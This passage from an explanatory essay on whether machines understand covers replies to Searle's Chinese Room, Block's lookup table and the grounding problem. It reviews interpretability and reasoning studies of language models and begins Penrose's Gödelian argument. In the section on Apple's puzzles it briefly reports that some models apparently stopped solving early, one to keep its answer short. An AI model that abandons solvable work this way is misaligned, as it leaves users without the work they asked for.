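
The brain simulator reply is based on a different program, which copies the neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain, synapse by synapse, as she reads a story and answers questions. If she understands the story, it seems the machine must too.

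Searle found this reply odd coming from supporters of strong AI, who were supposed to believe that one can understand the mind without studying the brain. He then imagined replacing the computer with water pipes. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, and the man opens and closes valves as the program tells him to, until the Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Neither the man nor the pipes understands Chinese. Searle concluded that the program copies the pattern of neuron firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

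In the original room, we could rely on the man's own report that he understood nothing. With the pipes, we have no such report, only the intuition that plumbing doesn't think. But thinking would be just as hard to see if we walked around inside a hugely enlarged brain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case for Searle. Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one at a time. Surgeons replace each one with an artificial neuron that Searle operates by radio from the room, following a program. Every replacement does exactly what the old neuron did, so Otto goes on talking as before. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought Searle would have to say that Otto gradually stops meaning anything by his words, even though he keeps talking normally. It would be strange for Otto to lose all understanding and never mention it. The lack of a sharp line between understanding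 and not understanding is no problem, since there isn't one between having hair and being bald either.

### Other minds and other machines

The other minds reply is close to Turing's point that we also judge other people by what they say and do. If a computer behaves just as well, we should treat it the same way.

Searle answered that he was asking what we attribute to other people when we say they have minds, not how we know that they have them. He admitted that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would find it irresistible to think that it had a mind. But he thought we would drop that belief if we learned that a man inside was following rules for handling meaningless symbols, because we could then explain the robot's behaviour without supposing that it had thoughts.

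Searle's answer works against anyone who thinks understanding is just behaviour. His claim about the robot is weaker. A complete account of a friend's neurons might also explain everything she says without mentioning her thoughts, but we wouldn't conclude that she had none. Learning that a program controls the robot is a reason to deny it a mind only if we already know that programs can't produce minds.

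Searle had no real objection to the last of the classic replies, the many mansions reply. Its supporters say that digital computers are just the current technology, and that if minds depend on some special causal process, engineers will eventually build machines that have it. Searle agreed that this might happen, but said that the reply redefines strong AI as whatever artificially produces a mind. He was disputing the claim that the right program is enough to produce one. In 1990, he called it "up for grabs" whether anything other than a biological system could think.

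### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland attacked the third axiom with a parallel argument about light. In 1864, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A sceptic at the time could have argued as follows:

| | Searle's argument | The sceptic's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | Programs are formal | Electricity and magnetism are forces |
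| Axiom 2 | Minds have contents | The essential property of light is luminance |
| Axiom 3 | Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics | Forces by themselves are not enough for luminance |
| Conclusion | Programs are not enough for minds | Electricity and magnetism are not enough for light |

To support the third axiom, the sceptic asks us to imagine a man waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. If Maxwell is right, the magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should fill with light, but it stays pitch-black.

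The sceptic is wrong, because the magnet does produce waves of the same kind as light. The man waves it about 10<sup>15</sup> times too slowly for anyone to see them. But in the 1860s, Maxwell would have had trouble convincing an audience of this. The Churchlands argue that we know as little about meaning today as people knew about light then, so our inability to see any understanding in the room is poor evidence that symbol-handling can't produce it.

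Searle replied that light can be explained by physical causes, while symbols, considered as symbols, have no physical powers. This reply has the same problem as before, since the changing voltages in a working computer are as physical as Maxwell's waves.

A better reason for caution about the analogy is that Maxwell had equations that gave the right speed for light, while nobody has a comparable theory linking computation to meaning. The luminous room therefore weakens the support for axiom 3 without showing that the axiom is false, and Churchland and Churchland claimed no more than this. They agreed with Searle that the Chinese Room doesn't understand Chinese. They thought that programs built from explicit rules had the wrong design, because they were slow and clumsy at tasks that brains do easily, such as recognising objects. They had more hope for artificial neural networks, in which many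 simple units work at once.

Searle extended his argument to these networks with the Chinese gym, a hall full of English speakers who each do the job of one unit. Nobody in the gym understands Chinese. Churchland and Churchland replied that no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English, though the whole brain does. A gym would also be far too small to simulate a brain. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with about 10<sup>3</sup> connections each, so a simulation with one person per connection would need 10<sup>14</sup> people, more than 10,000 times Earth's population.

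Searle's best response is that one man with enough time could do all the gym's calculations himself, one after another. He is right, so if the original argument works against ordinary programs, doing many calculations at once doesn't by itself exempt neural networks from it.

### Scale and speed

The magnet example misleads us because the magnet moves so slowly. Several critics think the Chinese Room misleads us in the same way, because a man with a rule book works far more slowly than a computer and on a far smaller scale. Two calculations show how large the difference is.

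Suppose first that the rule book is a plain lookup table, with a line for every possible message and an answer next to it. If each message has 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, the table needs

$$10{,}000^{20} = (10^4)^{20} = 10^{80} \text{ lines,}$$

which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these messages are gibberish, and a single line saying "I don't follow" could deal with them. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), used a lower figure. He started from an estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of 20 words and assumed, arbitrarily, that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. A table of that size would fit in a large data centre.

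But a table with one reply for each message would treat every message as the start of a new conversation, so it couldn't answer "Why?" or "What did he do next?" To answer those questions, the table needs a line for every possible conversation up to that point. With 10<sup>15</sup> choices for each sentence, six sentences give 10<sup>90</sup> possible conversations. For the 100 sentences of an hour's conversation, Block's figure is 10<sup>1500</sup>. A real rule book couldn't list all the answers in advance, so it has to compute them, which means breaking messages into parts, keeping track of what people have said and working out replies that nobody wrote down.

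Block nevertheless considered a lookup table that could hold a conversation. In his thought experiment, a team of programmers records every sensible conversation that somebody could type in an hour. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. After each reply, it searches again for conversations that begin with everything typed so far by both sides. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything it says, including any clever puns.

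Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but the credit belongs to the grandmasters. Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, not that anyone could build it, because he was attacking the idea that being intelligent simply means being able to give sensible replies. He concluded that how a system produces its replies also matters. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a response to Block, disputes this and attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

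Block seems right that a lookup table would not be intelligent even if it passed the Turing test. This supports Searle's view that passing the test is not enough for understanding, but not his view that no program is enough. Block objected to one kind of process, and he expected that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own. Searle's description of a man matching squiggles with squoggles makes it easy to picture a lookup table, but we shouldn't assume that a rule book that works out its answers would also lack understanding.

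A large language model is a rule book that works out its answers. Suppose the man has to carry out the calculations of a model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, the model needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. At one operation a second, without breaks, a single token takes him

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{11} \text{ seconds}}{3.16 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds per year}} \approx 6{,}300 \text{ years.}$$

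A 20-token answer would take about 127,000 years. The parameters would fill 200 million pages at 500 to a page, and Searle's answer to the systems reply requires the man to memorise them all.

These figures are a good reason to distrust our intuitions about the room. We picture somebody leafing through a book and passing out a note, when the calculation for a single word would take longer than recorded history. But the figures don't show that the room understands anything, because a vast number of multiplications is not obviously closer to understanding than a few.

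According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the critics disagree about whether speed matters. Dennett held that it is essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't keep up with its surroundings isn't intelligent in practice. The philosopher Tim Maudlin denied that slowness rules out thought. Meeting aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages.

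Maudlin seems right about understanding. Dennett's view would also be a problem for strong AI, because the man and a fast computer run the same program. If only the computer understands, running the right program isn't enough. A consistent supporter of strong AI has to say that the room understands Chinese, though extremely slowly.

### Searle's biological view

Searle added a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds. He inferred that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's, and that neither it nor the brain could produce a mind just by running a program. His example was thirst, some kinds of which occur when a molecule called angiotensin II makes neurons fire in a brain region called the hypothalamus. He considered thinking to be a biological process, like digestion or photosynthesis. He called this view "biological naturalism", according to the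 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Something without neurons might still be able to think. Searle compared the brain to a petrol engine. An electric engine works differently but can drive a car just as fast if it has the same power output. We know which property of an engine matters, but Searle never says which property of the brain matters for thought. Churchland and Churchland point out that not all of the brain's properties can matter, since an artificial mind wouldn't need to smell bad when it rots, as a brain does.

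They also describe an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea, the part of the inner ear that detects sound, built by the engineer Carver Mead's group. These chips respond to real light and sound and produce output very similar to that of the natural organs, although they contain none of the brain's chemicals. For these jobs, at least, the organisation of the circuits mattered rather than the chemistry. If this is also true of understanding, a computer might have the right causal powers. Searle can reject this possibility only by appealing to axiom 3 again, so his biological view gives him no separate argument against strong AI.

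Searle could still be right that biology matters. People knew that willow bark relieved pain long before anybody knew why, and nobody else can say exactly how brains produce consciousness. But until somebody identifies the relevant powers of the brain, we can't use his view to tell whether a new kind of machine has them.

We couldn't find out whether a machine understands by watching what it does. Searle had no sympathy for critics who accept that computers understand arithmetic but insist that they could never fall in love or have a sense of humour. He agreed with AI researchers that such critics change their standard whenever a program meets it. A computer can easily print "I love you, Suzy", but he thought it understood arithmetic no better than love.

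The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle this raises about evolution. If a creature without understanding could behave exactly like one with it, natural selection could not favour the one that understands. Searle can reasonably reply that evolution had to work with living tissue, and that understanding may be how living tissue produces such flexible behaviour, even if a machine could produce the same behaviour another way. But this reply also means his argument sets no limit on what a machine can do.

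## Do language models understand? Arguments and experiments

Searle imagined a rule book that programmers had written, but nobody writes the rules of a large language model. Engineers choose the layout of a network with billions of adjustable numbers, and training on text sets those numbers. As a result, engineers can't simply read off how the model arrives at an answer. But they can measure every number inside it and change any of them to see what happens, so they can test claims about functional understanding by experiment.

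### How a language model produces text

During training, the model receives a passage of text that breaks off, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A standard procedure then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and the process repeats with another passage. Even after further training, the model writes an answer one token at a time. It calculates the probabilities, picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and calculates again.

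Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and revise the list in a series of layers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. If "water", "mud" and "fish" come before "bank", they shift its numbers away from finance and towards rivers. Other layers work on one token at a time and add stored associations, such as that a cat is a mammal. The model converts the numbers from the last layer into probabilities for the next token.

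In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) reject what they call the deflationary view, that a language model just counts words on an enormous scale and writes "dog" after "The best pet is a" because that is what usually follows. If this view were right, a language model would be much like Block's machine with its table of recorded conversations. They argue that the training task doesn't determine how a network performs it. For example, a student who has to predict the last line of thousands of proofs could memorise them or learn some mathematics.

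### The grounding problem and the octopus

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad restated Searle's worry as the symbol grounding problem, which is the question of how symbols can mean something to the system that handles them and not only to the people who read them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Looking up unknown symbols would lead only to more unknown symbols, so the learner would never reach a meaning.

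Harnad's solution was to tie the basic symbols to the senses. A child who can pick out horses and stripes by sight can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and will recognise the first zebra she sees. On this account, most words can get their meaning from other words, as long as some connect directly to things.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, alone on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it spots patterns well enough to learn to predict one islander's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. It manages small talk, and when the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can get by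 with vague praise. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus can't invent anything useful because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker uses them to communicate. They argued that text contains only the words, so a system that learns only from text can't learn the relation. A 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. Much of the paper concerned the energy that training uses and the prejudices in the training text.

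In *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, Bishop (2020) drew the strongest conclusion, that computation can't understand anything. He also made a claim that researchers can check, that a trained network has no internal representation of the relationships between its training examples.

Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so learning mostly from text need not lead to the failure in Bender and Koller's story. This doesn't refute their argument, which was about meaning, and a chatbot's training text contains far more about bears than two islanders would ever mention. Without that failure, though, their argument is like Searle's in denying that the system understands while accepting everything it can do.

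### Where a model's words could get their meaning

Some philosophers reply that a concept's meaning lies in its role among other concepts. Nobody grasps "bachelor" without connecting it to "man" and "unmarried". On this view, a model that has learned such connections from text has what it needs to understand, and the circular definitions in Harnad's dictionary are no obstacle.

Connections between words can't fix the meaning of every word, though they seem to for "bachelor". Suppose somebody swapped "left" and "right" in every book ever written. The words would still form the same pattern of connections, but those two would each refer to the wrong side. The pattern alone therefore can't determine which side "left" refers to.

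Another reply is that training itself ties a model's internal states to the world. Beckmann and Queloz describe a version by the philosophers Mollo and Millière, which builds on a common account of biological function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive. Similarly, training keeps the internal states that improve a model's predictions. If a state improved them by responding to mentions of a certain bridge, its function is to represent that bridge, and the model makes an error if the state becomes active for a different one. The state is connected to the bridge through the people who saw it and wrote about it.

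An objection to this reply is that training rewards a model for predicting what people write, which is sometimes false. A state that tracked a popular myth about the bridge would do just as well in training as one that tracked the truth. Still, most of what people know about Napoleon also came from other people's writing, and they can think about Napoleon. The reply is plausible for things that many people have described accurately. Like the first reply, it requires the model to have internal states that respond to particular things and connect with one another in the right way.

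### One concept for many descriptions

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections, and sort the evidence into three tiers of functional understanding. Conceptual understanding means connecting different descriptions of the same thing. State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts and tracking changes in those facts. Principled understanding means connecting many facts through a rule that explains them.

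One proposed example of conceptual understanding comes from Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers in this field think a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity, and they call this direction a feature. A layer can hold many more features than it has units because the directions may overlap slightly. Each unit then takes part in many features, so researchers learn little from looking at one unit. The Anthropic team therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each pattern of activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list.

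One of the millions of features they found responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was its name, a description such as "the colored bridge in SF", text about it in another language or a picture. Other bridges and San Francisco landmarks activated the feature only weakly. The researchers then set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude, which normally answered that it was an AI without a body, answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

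Word-counting doesn't explain why a photograph and a French sentence activate the same feature. The forced answer also matters because it shows that the feature influences what the model writes, rather than only responding to the bridge. Researchers still disagree about how reliably sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses, so the evidence is strongest for features that change the model's output when researchers manipulate them.

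### Facts in two steps

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model could answer "Austin" because the word often appears near "Dallas" in text, or it could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The researchers found features for Texas that became active along the way, although the question never mentions Texas. When they replaced the activity of those features with the activity that California produces, the model answered "Sacramento".

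The swap shows that the model used an intermediate step, and that the second step works for more than one state. It would not have changed the answer if the model had relied only on a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin". The researchers also found such a link, so the model was reasoning and using a shortcut at the same time.

### A board that the model never saw

Othello is a good test of whether a model can keep track of a changing situation. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and all the trapped discs then change colour. Because one move can flip discs all over the board, a list of moves doesn't directly show the current colour of the disc on each square.

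Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model only on lists of Othello moves, without the rules or any picture of the board. It learned to produce legal moves almost every time. To rule out memorised games, they removed from training every game that began with a certain opening, a quarter of the possible games. The model played legally in those games as well.

To find out whether the model kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes, which are small separate programs that predict from the model's internal activity whether a square is black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong about only 1.7% of squares, but they were fairly complex, and simpler ones failed. The complex probes may therefore have computed most of the board state themselves instead of reading it from the model.

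Nanda and colleagues (2023) resolved this by using simple probes to detect "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". These probes were almost perfectly accurate because the model represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move.

Both teams also edited the model's internal board, for example by flipping a disc from black to white. The model then chose moves that were legal on the edited board but illegal in the actual game. This is better evidence than the probes because it shows that the board representation guided the moves, whereas a probe can find information that has no effect on a network's output.

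Later work found limits to this representation. The model relies on it less near the end of a game, possibly because simple shortcuts are good enough once few squares are left. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Othello models use the board when they learn something new. They assigned a 0 or 1 at random to each board position, gave a model 100 examples and checked its predictions for other games. A model that relied on the board would give the same answer for any two games that reached the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, while an identical network with no Othello training scored 0.71.

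The trained models tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. They seemed to use only as much of the board as their original task required. But Othello training helped a lot when the new task came with more examples. The trained transformer correctly identified which player had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. So the model represents the board, but it doesn't always use that representation where a person would.

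### Adding on a clock

The clearest case of principled understanding comes from a tiny transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 gives 2. Their clock had 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. They trained the network on many correct sums without giving it the rule.

It soon got all the training sums right while doing badly on new ones, which is what memorising would produce. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on new sums shot up to almost 100%. The researchers worked out from the network's parameters what it had learned to do. For 55 + 71, it goes through these steps:

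1. It turns each number into an angle. One position on the clock is 360 ÷ 113 ≈ 3.19 degrees, so 55 becomes 175.2 degrees and 71 becomes 226.2 degrees.
2. It adds the angles, using a formula from school trigonometry: cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, together with the matching formula for the sine. The total is 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn and 41.4 degrees more.
3. It compares this position with the angle of every possible answer and takes the cosine of the difference. The angle for 13 is also 41.4 degrees, so the difference is 0 and the score is 1, the highest possible.

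Nobody has to tell the network to subtract 113, because going round the circle does it automatically. One problem is that 12 and 14 score 0.998, which is almost as high as the right answer. The network solves this by doing the same calculation on five circles at once, each with a different frequency. At frequency 2, for example, every step turns the hand twice as far. The calculation below uses three frequencies chosen for illustration:

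| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.443 | 2.4 |
| 69 | −1.000 | 0.998 | 0.849 | 0.8 |

The number 69 scores very high at frequency 2 and as low as possible at frequency 1. Only 13 has a perfect score on every circle.

The researchers switched off parts of the network at different stages of training and found that this method developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised sums. The training procedure penalised large parameters, which discouraged storing thousands of separate answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped when the memorised answers faded.

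This is a counterexample to Bishop's claim that trained networks don't represent the relationships between their training examples, because the circuit represents exactly what connects the sums. But the network is very small, has one narrow skill, and was trained under conditions that favoured a simple solution.

Large models are messier. Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of 92 with separate calculations of the sum's last digit and last two digits. Beckmann and Queloz call such a model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some of which apply a principle while others rely on memory or crude associations. In logic problems, for instance, researchers found a circuit that checks whether a conclusion follows, but mechanisms that respond to how plausible the statements sound can override it.

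Another experiment partly separated the two kinds of mechanism. Merullo and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of a model that mattered for only a few inputs. The model got much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically.

### Right definitions, wrong examples

A person who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out that exams depend on this, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, consistent ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and write every haiku wrongly too, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. If a model can go wrong in ways that no person would, passing the same exam is much weaker evidence that it understands.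 The name "potemkin" comes from the villages of Russian legend that were only facades.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it correctly said that the words didn't rhyme.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still misclassified examples of it about 28% of the time, while guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. In these cases, it also failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met certain conditions, and failed equally often to edit one.

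In another test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify its own work. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. Two models trained to reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so at most 2% of the time. But DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, so being consistent didn't make it good at applying concepts.

The paper has no human scores for comparison. To address the worry that the tasks were too hard, the researchers gave examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make. The rhyme example is convincing. But the classification test also covered psychological biases in Reddit posts, which I would expect people to disagree about more often, so the 28% figure is hard to interpret.

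All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, but a similar gap persists in some newer models, though its size depends heavily on the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examines reasoning about what other people know. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed packet of crisps that have gone mouldy. A model may answer correctly that she doesn't know about the mould, but then predict that she will complain to the shop instead of paying. On a test called SimpleToM, models did between 21 and 72 percentage points worse at predicting or judging behaviour than at answering the direct question about knowledge. On another test, OpenToM, the gap was never more than 8.5 points, and prompting the models differently recovered part of the loss.

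### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to tides and falling objects. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that could predict orbits as Kepler did would also learn Newton's law.

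Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that had already learned this law should have needed very few examples to predict the force.

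The model's force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted these predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all nonsense. One consisted of a cosine of a cosine of a planet's mass. They also gave a simple method the true positions, speeds and masses, and the same search on that method's predictions recovered Newton's law every time.

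The team also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text is full of Newtonian physics. Each model received the positions of an orbiting planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the results were poor, but the team did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise that a law they could easily have stated was relevant.

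In a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found out why the original network had failed. It had received positions as thousands of separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. A network with a poor map of space can't calculate distances, so it can't calculate gravity. The researchers gave their own transformer ordinary coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

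What the new network learned depended on how much of the past it could use. The researchers measured how well simple probes could recover various quantities from its internal activity, where 1 is a perfect fit:

| Past positions available | Force of gravity | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network represented orbits as Kepler did when given 100 positions, and as Newton did when given two. In Newton's physics, two recent positions are enough to determine the next one, so limiting the network to two gave it part of the answer. All the orbits also had the same central mass, which made the problem easier than the original. Liu and colleagues used probes but did not edit the network's internal forces, so their evidence is weaker than the evidence from Othello.

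The follow-up shows that transformers can represent Newtonian forces, but that training for accurate prediction doesn't favour this representation. The Kepler-like network made better long-range predictions because its method was less sensitive to noise. The original finding therefore still holds in one important respect, since excellent predictions don't show that a model has learned the underlying law.

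### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks needs at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves required.

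The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did well on easy versions of the puzzle, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. As they approached that size, they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Shojaee and colleagues reported that giving the models an explicit method for solving the puzzle didn't help, and concluded that the models had no general ability to solve such problems.

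Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, found a serious mistake in another of the puzzles. The models had to get pairs of people across a river in a boat that held three. This is impossible with six or more pairs, but the models were given a score of zero for failing to do it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing of his reply, also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Almost all the programs worked, though he ran only a few trials.

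The river-crossing objection is decisive for the large versions of that puzzle. The program is less convincing evidence, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model could have memorised the solution. Lack of space doesn't explain the Tower of Hanoi failures. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, so eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. Most of the models failed before nine disks. Lawsen suggests that they chose to stop early, and quotes one that stopped to avoid making its answer too long.

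Small errors probably account for much of the rest. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets all *T* tokens right with probability *p*<sup>*T*</sup>. At 99.9% accuracy per token, the chance of a perfect solution for eight disks is 0.999<sup>2550</sup>, or about 8%. A person who understood the puzzle perfectly might also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves, although most people would notice and correct it.

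*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) supports this explanation. Its method asks a language model for one move at a time, discards suspicious answers and repeats the question until one answer leads the others by a set number of votes. This solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. The model could evidently work out each move but was not reliable enough to make thousands in a row. The program around it also contributed by breaking up the task and counting the votes. *LEAD* (2026) is better designed than the original study to locate such failures, because it supplies the winning strategy and records wrong choices of move separately from errors in tracking the disks.

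### Functional and conscious understanding

Language models have functional understanding of some things. The Othello model keeps track of a board it was never shown, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a fact about Texas to answer a question about Dallas, and the small network adds numbers it has never added before. In each case, researchers identified the structure responsible, and in the first two they changed the output by editing that structure, so "stochastic parrot" is a poor description of these systems.

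The failures show that this understanding is patchy. A model may have the right concept and not apply it, or rely on a shortcut that fails when the task changes. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person, and unfamiliar problems are a better test. In 2025, Beckmann and Queloz thought models were still poor at discovering new principles while working on a problem. Scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games rose during 2026, which suggests that newer models are much better at it.

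None of these experiments can settle whether a model has conscious understanding, because they show only what a program computes and how its parts affect one another. Searle could accept all the results. The man in his Chinese room could carry out the clock method by hand, using tables of sines and cosines labelled in symbols he didn't recognise, and he would apply the principle correctly without knowing that he was adding. A supporter of strong AI could accept the same results and answer that the whole system understands.

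To infer awareness from a circuit, we would need a theory of which physical or computational processes produce awareness, and researchers have not agreed on one. We can ask people about their inner lives, but a model's answers about its own are much weaker evidence, because it learned to talk about such things from text by people who have one. Researchers also made Claude describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge by amplifying a single feature inside the model.

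The failures don't settle the question either. A student who can define a sonnet but writes a bad one is conscious the whole time.

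## The theorem behind Penrose's argument

Unlike Searle's argument, which allows a computer to do anything a person can do, Penrose's argument implies that computers will fall short of people at mathematics. Penrose started from a theorem that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Turing's work soon made it possible to restate the theorem in terms of computers. Penrose used it to argue that mathematicians don't work by computation, but the theorem itself is only about formal systems and machines, and logicians accept it whatever they think of his argument.

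### Searches that never end

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 8 = 3 + 5 and 100 = 3 + 97. We could write a program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts if it reaches an even number that isn't the sum of two primes. The conjecture is true if and only if this program never halts.

Logicians call a statement that can take this form a Π<sub>1</sub> sentence (Penrose also calls it a P-sentence). Penrose (2012), in *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, gives two proven examples, Fermat's last theorem and Lagrange's theorem, which states that every natural number is the sum of four squares, counting 0 as a square. Stapp (1994), in *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?*, turns Lagrange's theorem into a search for the smallest number that is not the sum of *n* squares, where *n* is the input. The search halts at 2 if *n* is 1, at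 3 if *n* is 2 and at 7 if *n* is 3, but it never halts if *n* is 4.

If a Π<sub>1</sub> sentence is false, we can find that out by running the program for long enough, but we can never learn that one is true this way, because the next case might always be the exception. We know that Stapp's search runs forever for four squares only because Lagrange proved it.

### Formal systems

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which theorems can be derived and checked mechanically. The standard one for arithmetic is Peano arithmetic, or PA. One of its axioms is that adding 1 to a natural number never gives 0. PA also includes the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then all natural numbers have it.

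Because a computer can check any proof in a formal system, it can also list all the theorems. It goes through every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and keeps the ones that are correct proofs. A formal system therefore amounts to a machine that prints theorems. In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman (1995) points out that, conversely, we can recast any such machine as a formal system.

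A formal system is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. A sound system must be consistent, since a statement and its denial can't both be true. An inconsistent system is useless, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, including 0 = 1.

A consistent system that includes PA can prove false sentences, but not false Π<sub>1</sub> sentences. Feferman credits this observation to the mathematician David Hilbert. Suppose such a system *F* proves that a certain program never halts, but the program halts after 500 steps. A proof in *F* can trace those 500 steps and show that the program does halt. *F* then proves both a statement and its denial, so it is inconsistent. A system that includes PA is therefore consistent exactly when every Π<sub>1</sub> sentence it proves is true.

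### Penrose's derivation

Penrose presented the theorem in *Shadows of the Mind* in terms of Turing machines. The derivation has six steps:

1. List all the computations that take one number as input: C<sub>0</sub>(n), C<sub>1</sub>(n), C<sub>2</sub>(n) and so on. This is possible because every program is a finite string of symbols, so we can put the programs in order of length and then alphabetically.
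2. Suppose that A is a sound procedure for establishing that computations never halt. It takes two numbers, q and n, and it halts only if C<sub>q</sub>(n) never halts. If A can't establish this, it runs forever.
3. Let q equal n. A(n,n) depends on only one number, so it must be somewhere on the list. If it is number k, then A(n,n) is the same computation as C<sub>k</sub>(n), whatever n is.
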